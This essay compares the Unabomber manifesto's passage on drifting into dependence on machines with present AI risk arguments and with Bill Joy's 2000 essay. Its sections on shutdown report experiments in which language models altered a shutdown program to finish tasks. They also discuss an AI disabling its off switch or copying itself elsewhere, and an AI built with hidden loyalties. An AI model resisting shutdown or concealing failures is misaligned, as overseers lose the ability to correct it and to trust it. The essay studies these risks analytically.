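# Comparisons between the Unabomber manifesto and AI risk arguments

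## Kaczynski, his manifesto and the arguments for AI risk

Theodore Kaczynski's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), better known as the Unabomber manifesto, is an essay of about 35,000 words against modern technology. Kaczynski, a serial bomber, got it published by threatening to kill again. In a few paragraphs, he warned that people might drift into depending on intelligent machines until the machines were in effective control. Academics, AI companies and governments now discuss how humans might lose control of advanced AI, and both admirers and opponents of AI safety have likened his warning to these concerns. "AI risk arguments" here means arguments that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. AI safety advocates are people who accept such arguments and want AI built securely, slowed, paused or banned, though they disagree about which.

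### The bomber and his essay

Kaczynski was born in Chicago in 1942, entered Harvard at 16, published in leading mathematics journals and taught at Berkeley until he abruptly quit. In 1971 he bought a plot outside Lincoln, Montana, and built a cabin there without plumbing or electricity. Between 1978 and 1995 he planted or mailed 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23, according to *Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, has died in federal prison* (Balsamo and Whitehurst, 2023), or 24, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). Some of the victims worked with computers, including Hugh Scrutton, a computer rental store owner whom he killed, and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom he maimed in 1993. The other two people he killed were an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. The FBI says he picked victims at random from library research, while The Spokesman-Review,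 a newspaper in Washington state, describes them as specific people he associated with technology and the destruction of nature. Both accounts may be partly right, since he could have searched for a type of person without caring much which one he found. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in a prison medical centre on 10 June 2023, aged 81. Four people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that he had killed himself, according to WHYY's *‘Unabomber’ Ted Kaczynski died by suicide in prison medical center* (2023).

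In 1995 the bomber, still unidentified, promised to stop killing if the New York Times or the Washington Post printed his essay in full within 90 days. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication for public safety. On 19 September the Post printed it as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies, and the two papers split the cost, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Papers Publish Unabomber’s Manuscript*. Arthur Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, reasoned that if the killings continued anyway, the papers would have lost only the newsprint. Robert Blackmore, a retired journalism professor, said the papers were giving in to blackmail.

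The FBI also hoped that a reader would recognise the author, and this worked. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, had suspected her brother-in-law before she saw the text. David took longer to persuade, but he eventually supplied old letters. FBI analysts matched the language of the letters to the essay, and agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996.

### The manifesto's argument in five steps

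Kaczynski wrote as "we" and signed as FC, for Freedom Club, though he worked alone. He numbered his paragraphs, which makes the essay easy to cite. Much of it attacks what he called leftism, by which he meant a psychological type more than a party, but his case against technology does not depend on that part. The rest can be summarized in five steps.

1. Modern society frustrates a basic human need (paragraphs 33–44 and 59–67). Kaczynski named this need the power process: people need to have goals, to work for them and to reach at least some of them, and most people need to do so on their own initiative. He sorted human drives into those that take trivial effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that nobody can satisfy however hard they try. Only drives that take serious effort, and reward it, serve the need. Industrial life, he claimed, leaves few of them. Food and shelter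 now cost little more than obedience at work, while safety from a badly run nuclear plant depends on strangers whom no individual can influence. People fill the gap with "surrogate activities", artificial goals such as stamp collecting or, in his view, most of science.

2. Technology is one system (121). Its parts depend on one another, so nobody can discard the bad ones and keep the good. His example was medicine, which cannot advance far without chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy to pay for the equipment.

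3. Each advance looks good by itself, but together they remove freedom (127–128). When cars first appeared they took nothing from anyone who preferred to walk. Then traffic grew, and with it came licences, insurance and traffic lights. Cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work, and a machine that had been optional became one they had to use. Kaczynski thought it would have been absurd to resist the telephone, or almost any other single invention. His complaint was about the sum.

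4. Reform fails (133). Laws, customs and ethical codes all lapse sooner or later, whereas a technique, once people know it, stays available for as long as the civilisation lasts. Suppose a society banned the genetic engineering of human beings. The knowledge would still be there on the day the ban weakened, and what followed would be irreversible. Reformers also tend to relax after a victory, he added, while the scientists stay busy in their laboratories (132).

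5. So people must destroy the technological system, meaning modern technology together with the organisations that run it (166 and 179). Revolutionaries should add to the stresses within it and spread an ideology hostile to technology, so that after a breakdown nobody can put it back together. He wanted factories destroyed and technical books burned. He granted that a sudden collapse would kill many people (167), and still thought it better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

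The argument depends heavily on its first step, because Kaczynski defined freedom by it. In paragraph 94, he wrote that being free means going through the power process with real goals and without supervision, and controlling the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, alone or in a small group. Anyone under the power of a large organisation is therefore unfree, however kindly it uses that power. The third step then follows almost automatically, since nearly any invention that depends on a power grid, a traffic code or a hospital counts as a loss of freedom. A reader who takes freedom to mean a wide choice of work, partners and places to live would count many of the same inventions as gains.

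The manifesto offers little good evidence that the power process is a need, or that industry is what frustrates it. Kaczynski asserted that "primitive man" suffered less stress than modern man, and he pointed to American frontier families, who lived through rapid change and isolation without, he thought, the psychological troubles of his own day. These impressions may be right, but he did not test them. The question also matters less to his argument because he said in paragraph 86 that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, since he found it demeaning to live on surrogate goals.

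The fourth step does not depend on any of this. It holds that a protection against a dangerous technology has to last indefinitely, because the technology has to get past it only once. Someone could accept that as a claim about politics without caring about the power process. But it is a strong claim, and Kaczynski gave little support for it. His contemporary example was American environmental law, which had seemed secure a few years earlier and was, he said, beginning to crumble. A few years of one country's legislation cannot show that no restraint will ever last. His other support was a set of general principles about history, which he himself described as rules of thumb with exceptions (110).

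### Three forms of the AI risk case

The case for AI risk has no single text like Kaczynski's manifesto. It has three main forms, which people hold with varying confidence, and a person can believe one and reject the others.

In a misaligned takeover, an AI with goals its makers did not intend seizes control from humans. People usually fear this from a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, because its overseers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews the debate, finds that people who discuss "AI loss of control" typically have this scenario in mind. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all address some version of it in their safety policies. Some critics reply that humans never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues make what seems a more useful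 criticism, that writers often move from losing control of an AI system to losing the power to shape the world without showing concretely how the first would cause the second.

In gradual disempowerment, people hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time because each step benefits them, and the economy, culture and the state respond less and less to what humans want. This can happen without any seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out this argument in 2025, wrote that humans would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a passage Chin and colleagues quote. This is the less common meaning of losing control, though some proponents think it is the more likely route. Chin and colleagues lend the argument some support. They think AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that the potential for such losses has existed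 for a long time. Others doubt that every such loss would be bad. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, for example, has argued that control over oneself is usually good but control over others often is not.

Of the three forms, this one is closest to the manifesto, especially under the definition of control that Chin and colleagues propose. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Kaczynski's power process also requires goals that are neither out of reach nor too easy. But the two definitions differ on who must achieve the goals. Chin and colleagues allow humanity as a whole to be in control, acting through whatever institutions serve it, and they think it could stay in control of what it cares about without directly controlling its AI systems. Kaczynski allowed only the individual or the small group. He wrote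 that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in it (117), which he considered as good as none. So if humanity reliably got what it chose through large, well-run institutions, Chin and colleagues would count it as in control, but Kaczynski would still consider it unfree.

The remaining form is a seizure of power by a few people who control AI. The AI does what its operators want, and the danger comes from their aims, so a technical method for making AI obedient would not help and might make matters worse. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) had already described a feedback loop in which the companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, use them to build the best products, and so gain more share. They thought this might concentrate power more than ever before. The argument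 for a possible coup needs a further premise, that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far. Concern about misuse of AI is standard among people who study its risks, but how far this further premise holds is much more open to dispute.

None of these arguments depends on Kaczynski's idea of the power process. A person who finds office work entirely satisfying has as much reason as anyone to fear that a machine might kill her or a small group might rule her. Kaczynski, by contrast, most feared a technological system that worked and kept its members comfortable.

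### Likeness of claims, likeness of remedies, and violence

People who compare Kaczynski with AI safety advocates often confuse three separate questions. One is whether their claims are alike, which requires comparing their premises. The answer does not show whether the claims are true, because someone who has committed murder can still be right about technology.

Another question is whether the remedies are alike. Kaczynski argued for destruction because he believed that technology is indivisible and that no restraint on it lasts, the second and fourth steps of his argument. Anyone who thinks governments can restrict one technology and leave the rest alone rejects both steps, and can share his worry about dependence without accepting his conclusion.

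Comparing texts cannot show whether AI risk arguments lead people to violence like Kaczynski's, because that is a question about what people do and why. Even in his own case, the path from belief to bombing is hard to trace. The revolution he called for in the manifesto "may or may not make use of violence" (4), and he said he killed for publicity. He argued that an unknown writer's words disappear in the mass of material that the media put out, so to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people" (96). But in his journal on 6 April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he wrote that he did not claim to act for the good of the human race: "I act merely from a desire for revenge." Balsamo and Whitehurst, who quote the entry, also report that a psychiatrist diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, and that he insisted he was sane. If a publisher had taken the essay in the 1970s,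 he would no longer have had the reason he gave in paragraph 96, but he might well still have wanted revenge.

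## The manifesto's passage on intelligent machines

The warning about machines fills only a few of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs and comes late, after Kaczynski has argued that reform cannot work. In paragraph 171, he supposes for the sake of argument that industrial society survives the next several decades, gets rid of its faults and runs smoothly. He then asks what kind of society it would be, and answers by dividing the possibilities into cases.

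### The branches

Kaczynski's first question is whether computer scientists will succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can (172). If they do, machines will do all the work, and the second question is whether people will let the machines make all their own decisions (173) or some people will keep control of them (174). He thought nobody could guess what the machines would do in the first case, and said only that the human race would be at their mercy. In the second, control over the large systems would belong to "a tiny elite" that no longer needed anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the others died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with a hobby, and would give "treatment" to anyone who was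 still dissatisfied. He thought people in its care might be happy but would have become domestic animals.

In paragraph 175, Kaczynski considers what happens if computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence and people still have to work. Machines take over the simpler tasks, and a growing number of people cannot get the training that the remaining jobs require. Those with jobs must be ever more skilled, reliable and docile, and the system uses psychological or biological means to make them so. In paragraph 176, he adds that the scenarios could be mixed. For example, machines might do everything important while people shine each other's shoes and drive each other around in taxis, which he calls a "thoroughly contemptible" way for the human race to end up.

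Kaczynski admitted that the list was incomplete (177), but he could think of no plausible outcome that was any more palatable. One obvious alternative is that people might control the machines jointly, through elections and courts, or by spreading ownership widely. He passed over this because he believed that a tiny elite already runs every large system, and because he considered one person's share in a collective decision worthless. Every branch also ends badly because he judged it by the power process. Under the kind elite nobody starves, but in his view life is still bad because it contains no serious goals. A reader who rejects that standard will still object to being exterminated, and may well object to being kept as a pet, but will find some of these branches much better than others.

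Kaczynski's conclusion also depends very little on AI, since he reaches it in paragraph 175 without assuming that AI is developed. If machines were proved unable to match human thought, AI risk arguments would lose most of their force, but Kaczynski could have cut two or three paragraphs and kept the rest of his argument.

Kaczynski gave no year for intelligent machines. His one dated prediction was that if the system survived "the next 40 to 100 years", which means until some time between 2035 and 2095, people would depend more than ever on large organisations, their qualities would to a significant extent be engineered, and only remnants of wild nature would be left. Progress in AI by 2026, whether fast or slow, can neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

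### Drift in paragraph 173

Most comparisons with AI risk arguments concern paragraph 173, which describes people gradually losing control to machines. As society's problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for humans to make intelligently. The machines are then in "effective control", and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

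Kaczynski's account does not require anyone to want the outcome. He expressly denied that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would "willfully seize" it. Each step is sensible when someone takes it, as in his example of the motor car, but the combined result is bad.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Position* that even incremental improvements in AI can lead to gradual disempowerment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, resembles the manifesto's passage even more closely. It describes AI systems that start by writing emails and end up managing supply chains beyond any human's capacity. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and shutting the systems off becomes more and more disruptive. According to the paper, the power of AI "does not stem from any outright seizure".

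But the arguments have different premises, first about why people hand decisions to machines. In paragraph 173, they do so because the results are better. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they have little choice, because firms that refuse to rely on AI fall behind firms that do, and an army without it would be outmatched. (Kaczynski gave competition this central role only in his later writing.) The difference matters for prevention, because people who only want better results can stop once they notice the danger, while a competitor who stops alone loses.

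They also differ over what people lose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that large institutions have tended to serve human interests partly because they needed human participation. A state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. Once AI can do their work, that reason disappears, and voting and consumer choice may lose their force as well. Paragraph 173 makes no such argument. The closest the manifesto comes is the claim in paragraph 174 that the masses will be "superfluous", but there Kaczynski was describing his other scenario, in which an elite is still in charge. Gradual disempowerment combines dependence on machines with human superfluity, which Kaczynski kept separate. This makes it a stronger argument, because it explains why dependence would turn out badly even if nobody wished people harm.

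Whittlestone and Clarke's 2022 version of the argument adds the premise that people may not understand AI systems well enough to be sure the systems do what their operators want. They thought a gradual takeover might be more plausible than a sudden one, with people not fully realising they were losing control until society depended almost entirely on AI. A police force might deploy AI to make a district safer and find out much later that the system had been driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. By then the problem might be very hard to correct. Kaczynski did not need this premise, because he would have said that people had lost their freedom even if the machines in paragraph 173 always made excellent decisions.

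*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models a small-scale counterpart to Kaczynski's second stage, in which people stop deciding for themselves. The model has one user and an AI that can only give advice. The AI gains power over events as fast as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers drive that rate. A developer may check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer could do will change with use. The model is more precise than anything in the manifesto, but it describes how a user could lose control and gives no evidence of how many users do.

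### Why this is not the takeover argument

The argument that a misaligned AI could take over starts from the machine's own goals. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises it, most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant resources, including energy and computing infrastructure. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then pursue its goals. People who hold this view generally think activating such a machine before solving the problem of its goals would be irreversible.

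The takeover argument does not require humans to depend on machines. A superintelligence could escape from a laboratory into a society that had never let a computer decide anything. Kaczynski said that it was impossible to guess how such machines would behave, but proponents of the takeover argument claim that the machines would at least seek resources and try to keep running, whatever their other goals. That claim is open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the formal results usually cited for it show power-seeking tendencies only for optimal behaviour in some mathematical models, and do not establish that trained systems will behave that way. The claim does not appear in paragraph 173, and anyone who cites that paragraph as an early warning of a robot uprising has misread it.

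### Turning the machine off

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid and its operators come to distrust it. On Kaczynski's account, they could switch it off, but the electricity would stop too, because the engineers who once balanced the grid by hand retired years ago. In a misaligned takeover, the engineers may still be available to run the grid, and the operators press the off switch, but the system keeps running because it has disabled the switch or copied itself elsewhere.

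Writers on AI risk often mention both obstacles together. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, notes that an AI might resist deactivation because it understands that being off would keep it from achieving its objectives, and that shutting down an AI built into power grids or the financial system could be ruinous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that other people may not allow a shutdown, an obstacle Kaczynski overlooked, perhaps because he wrote of the human race as if it acted as one. For example, many people have a stake in Bitcoin, and nobody can shut it down. Some people might even come to regard switching off an AI as murder.

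Experiments offer some evidence on whether machines resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes altered the shutdown program so that they could continue. One OpenAI model did so in most runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and occasionally even when it did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), telling the models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The resistance disappeared in the models they tested, and they concluded that it had come from ambiguity about which instruction mattered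 more. The Palisade researchers replied that some resistance persisted under explicit instructions, and that a model disabling its off switch to finish a task is worrying whatever the reason. The experiments show that the behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it, but they are weak evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves, and they tested only models from 2025 on an artificial task with nothing at stake.

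The two obstacles need different remedies, and simple mathematics shows why. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The proposed action is worth *U* to the human, and switching the machine off is worth 0. A human who knows *U* and chooses sensibly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop the machine when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0.

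Suppose the grid system proposes to reroute power, with an equal chance that this is worth +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 5, because half the time she allows a good action and half the time she blocks a bad one. So a machine whose objective is to do what the human wants, but which is unsure what that is, has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human sometimes makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore recommends giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives.

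On Kaczynski's premise, switching the system off is itself harmful. If doing so is worth −100, because the lights go out across the country, and the proposed action turns out to be worth −10, the human will leave the machine running. The bad action then goes ahead even though the machine waited for her decision and behaved perfectly. To change the result, someone has to make a shutdown less harmful by keeping trained engineers, manual controls and a second system, and by practising with the AI turned off. These measures would not help against a machine that had already disabled its switch.

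One proposal for preventing an AI from resisting shutdown could make dependence on it more dangerous. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, so that it would not resist when its overseers tried to do so. He sees difficulties, for example that the AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. A more immediate problem for anyone who relied on that AI for electricity would be losing power when it shut down.

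A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of the argument, disputes that the remedies are separate and contends that corrigible AI would solve gradual disempowerment. By "corrigible" the commenter means an AI that works as an extension of its user, so that people who use it become more capable instead of being replaced. Such an AI might well keep individual users competent, but it seems less likely to help a country in which every company has one and none can turn it off without falling behind its competitors.

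### Control by a few

Paragraph 174 belongs with the third form of AI risk argument, in which a few people use obedient AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the fullest recent treatment. It describes leaders who replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers who build loyalties into AI systems that nobody else can detect, and small groups that get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. All three scenarios depend on the premise that machines could do the work rulers now need other people to do, which Kaczynski had stated thirty years earlier.

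In Kaczynski's account, however, the elite already holds power and keeps it, rather than seizing it in a coup. It gains better techniques for controlling people and no longer needs their work. Davidson and his co-authors worry that somebody will take power illegitimately, and they want rules on how leaders may use AI, checks for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of access. Those measures would not have satisfied Kaczynski, who objected to rule by any elite, even a legitimate and benevolent one.

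The better techniques have partly arrived. Whittlestone and Clarke report that one company, Clearview AI, collected billions of images from websites, built a search engine for faces and licensed it to more than 600 law enforcement agencies without public scrutiny. The claim that people will become superfluous is much less certain. Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, takes the scenario seriously but defends nearly the opposite hypothesis, that intelligent machines will increase the hours people work, at least until machines can replace people entirely and reproduce as cheaply as people do. Even if he is wrong, an elite would not necessarily get rid of people it did not need. Rich societies support many pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners can vote, and the governments that support them still need the workers who expect to become pensioners. It is unclear whether that support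 would outlast the need for workers, and Kaczynski offered no evidence about it.

### Delegation in 2026

The drift claim is at least partly testable, because it is a prediction about what people do with capable machines. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025. Handing over a quarter of the company's AI research and development within six months is faster than the word "drift" suggests.

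There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic reports them about its own product, and its own models made the ratings behind the first number. Humans supervise the work that Claude "leads". An AI company is also far from a typical employer. At OpenAI, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues set AI agents to work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

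Companies are handing work over to AI, as Kaczynski predicted, but many seem to be doing so before they see the better results he expected to persuade them. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings, no more than the year before. Perhaps they expect the results later, or fear being left behind. Fear of being left behind would favour the competitive version of the argument over his.

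These figures bear on the second stage of paragraph 173, in which people let machines decide more. They provide almost no evidence about the third and fourth, in which people can no longer make the decisions themselves and can no longer stop. A company that delegates 80% of its coding might be able to take it all back next month with little trouble, while one that delegates 10% might find that nobody left on the staff understands that part. Testing the later stages would require measuring how long organisations could manage without their AI systems and how much worse they would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that an institution's dependence can keep an AI process going even if no single copy of the model runs continuously or has any desire for self-preservation.

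### Older than Kaczynski

None of the main ideas in paragraphs 173 and 174 was new in 1995. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be well treated, since the machines would still need people to feed and repair them. This closely resembles Kaczynski's comparison of future humans to domestic animals, except that Kaczynski has other people as the masters instead of machines. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace how Butler kept changing his mind. In 1865 he treated machines as extensions of the human body that might improve the species. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that they lived on people like parasites, exploiting humanity's preference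 for material over spiritual interests. His explanation, that people kept improving the machines because they believed it was in their interest, is essentially the drift argument.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and rely on a single global Machine for all their bodily needs. They grow physically feeble, and their world ends when the apparatus that repairs the Machine falls into disrepair. They die because they cannot live without the Machine and no longer know how to repair it, not because anyone has seized control. Taylor and Dorin report that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. They also describe a 1935 story by John W. Campbell with the opposite ending, in which a machine sees that the people it looks after have degenerated and leaves the planet so that they can learn to manage alone.

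Scientists took up the subject once they had computers. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In a radio talk that year he considered keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, an idea that *The Off-Switch Game* examines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, because they might not be able to intervene in time. Wiener's warning anticipated arguments about misaligned takeover, while Butler's and Forster's anticipated arguments about gradual disempowerment. Kaczynski came late to the disempowerment argument, and his main addition was to state it compactly and without a story.

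Some people who write about AI risk have certainly read Kaczynski. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes nearly all of paragraph 173, after noting that Kaczynski committed murder to publicize the warning. He uses it to show what might go wrong even if researchers built a superintelligence that shared human values, and follows it with five similar passages by other writers. His own argument that AI cannot be fully controlled relies on logical paradoxes and on impossibility results from fields such as control theory, and does not depend on Kaczynski.

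No AI risk author is known to have taken the idea of drifting into dependence from the manifesto. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the work of Kulveit and colleagues as building on Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which humanity goes out "with a whimper". The wording of *Superintelligence Strategy* is strikingly like Kaczynski's in places, but writers with the same worry about dependence could easily think of the off switch on their own. Visible borrowing tends to be second-hand. *Man and Machine* (2013), an essay on trust in AI, quotes paragraph 173, and Samothrakis discusses the extermination scenario of paragraph 174. Both cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had quoted Kaczynski in a magazine article in 2000.

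## Bill Joy's quotation of the manifesto in 2000

In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto in Wired, a technology magazine whose writers were mostly optimists, and told readers that he saw some merit in them. He did so even though one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target.

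### From Kurzweil's book to Joy's essay

Joy had found the paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with robots. Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference in 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of a preprint. Under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", Kurzweil had printed paragraphs 172 to 174, about drifting into dependence on machines and about rule by a tiny elite. He named their author only on the next page. Kurzweil explained in a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he deliberately covered them in this one.

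The extract ended before paragraph 175, which shows how little Kaczynski's conclusion depends on AI. It also mentioned the power process but left out the pages that explain the term. The extract therefore looked to readers like a self-contained warning about AI.

Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous" and "criminally insane". In a footnote he agreed with Gelernter, who had written that he would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto. Joy also thought Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but he did not think that saying so answered the argument, and he admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

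It is less clear what merit Joy saw in the passage. He read it as being about unintended consequences, and his examples were the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, and the spraying of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. In both cases, people interfered with a complex system and did not foresee the result. The drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described could happen even if people noticed their growing dependence, because they could still take each step for the sake of better results.

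Elsewhere in the essay, Joy came closer to the manifesto without citing it. He wrote that a series of small, sensible advances adds up to great power and great danger, which is nearly Kaczynski's complaint about the car. He also wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and can't be contained once released, which is similar to Kaczynski's reason for thinking that no ban lasts. But Joy believed that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, whereas Kaczynski called it a disaster for the human race in his opening sentence.

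Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis, referring to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis found this reassuring, but Kaczynski thought people would lose control by getting used to gradual changes.

### Self-replication and relinquishment

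Joy's main argument draws very little on the passage. He expected nanotechnology to produce machines that build things molecule by molecule, and he feared it, along with genetics and robotics, because the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe or tiny machine that reproduces can keep spreading after somebody releases it. Making a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and secret information, at least for a time. With the new technologies, he thought, knowledge alone would enable a small group or even one person to cause mass destruction. He imagined an engineered plague that killed selectively, and microscopic replicators that reduced all life to dust, a threat nanotechnologists called "gray goo".

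Paragraphs 172 to 174 contain nothing about self-replication. In Joy's argument, the danger comes largely from accidents and from extreme individuals, of whom Kaczynski was an obvious example. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Joy therefore quoted Kaczynski's warning about technology and also warned readers about what someone like him could do with it.

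Joy's fears about robots are the part of his essay closest to present AI risk arguments. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that it would then be only a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on what might follow. Moravec expected robots to displace humans much as mammals from North America had displaced most of the marsupials of South America. Joy found this "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec's scenario does support the conclusion that humans may lose out to machines, but the mechanism is different, because his robot industries price humans out of the market for energy and materials.

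Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had first considered settling other planets, but rejected the idea because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected defensive shields as about as dangerous as what they were meant to stop, since a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the life it was supposed to protect.

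Joy modelled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons extended to other countries. By his account, the United States reasoned that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. To enforce relinquishment, he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and online, and a code of ethics for scientists, who would need the courage to blow the whistle. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Kaczynski wanted to eliminate large organisations, so he could hardly have accepted a remedy that needed a worldwide inspectorate.

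The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. Biological weapons had little commercial value, and he conceded that the new technologies did not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty. Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. Markoff (2000), a journalist who interviewed him that March, reported that Joy doubted anyone could restrain commercial development, which by his own account was where most of the work was happening.

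### Hiding the author's name

Joy had been surprised to learn who wrote the passage, and he would hand friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage, and watch as they discovered the author. He did not report how they reacted. Kurzweil (2000) did something similar in *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, when he quoted paragraph 121, on the impossibility of keeping only the good parts of technology. He attributed it to "one observer" and named Kaczynski as its author after the quotation, though he had already mentioned him a few lines earlier as a man who would renounce all technology.

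Hiding Kaczynski's name at first is sensible because it removes two opposite biases. Readers who already know the name may reject the reasoning because of the murders. Kurzweil's book describes the other bias in a dialogue with an imaginary reader: people may suppose that anyone who went to such extremes must have strong feelings, and that a milder version of his views might be right. If readers find the passage convincing and recoil only on learning who wrote it, they were persuaded by the reasoning and need an objection to the reasoning itself.

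Joy's trial was too informal to show even that much. He picked a passage that had already troubled him, showed it to friends, and apparently didn't ask any of them for an opinion before they turned the page and saw who had written it. A better trial would randomly assign readers to see the passage with Kaczynski's name, with no name, or with the name of a respected scientist, and ask each how convincing it was.

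Even a perfect trial would measure only whether the passage persuades people, and bad arguments often do. This argument is easy to accept partly because Kaczynski claimed so little. He wrote that people "might easily" drift into dependence on machines and that a stage "may be reached" at which they cannot manage without them, but careful reading cannot show whether either will happen.

A reader can accept the three paragraphs Joy quoted without accepting the other 229. Kaczynski made his case for destroying industrial society elsewhere in the manifesto, on separate grounds. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen finds Kaczynski's philosophical premises highly implausible and rejects his theory as a whole. But he thinks some of the worries deserve serious attention, and notes that prominent defenders of human enhancement, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have come to share some of them.

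Some people who quoted Joy left out his qualifications. Markoff ended the quotation at "some merit in the reasoning", omitting the words that limited this judgment to a single passage. The publisher's note in *Technological Slavery* (2010), a collection of Kaczynski's writings, leaves out Joy's sentence about murderous actions and replaces "this single passage" with "Kaczynski's writing", so that Joy appears to endorse all of it.

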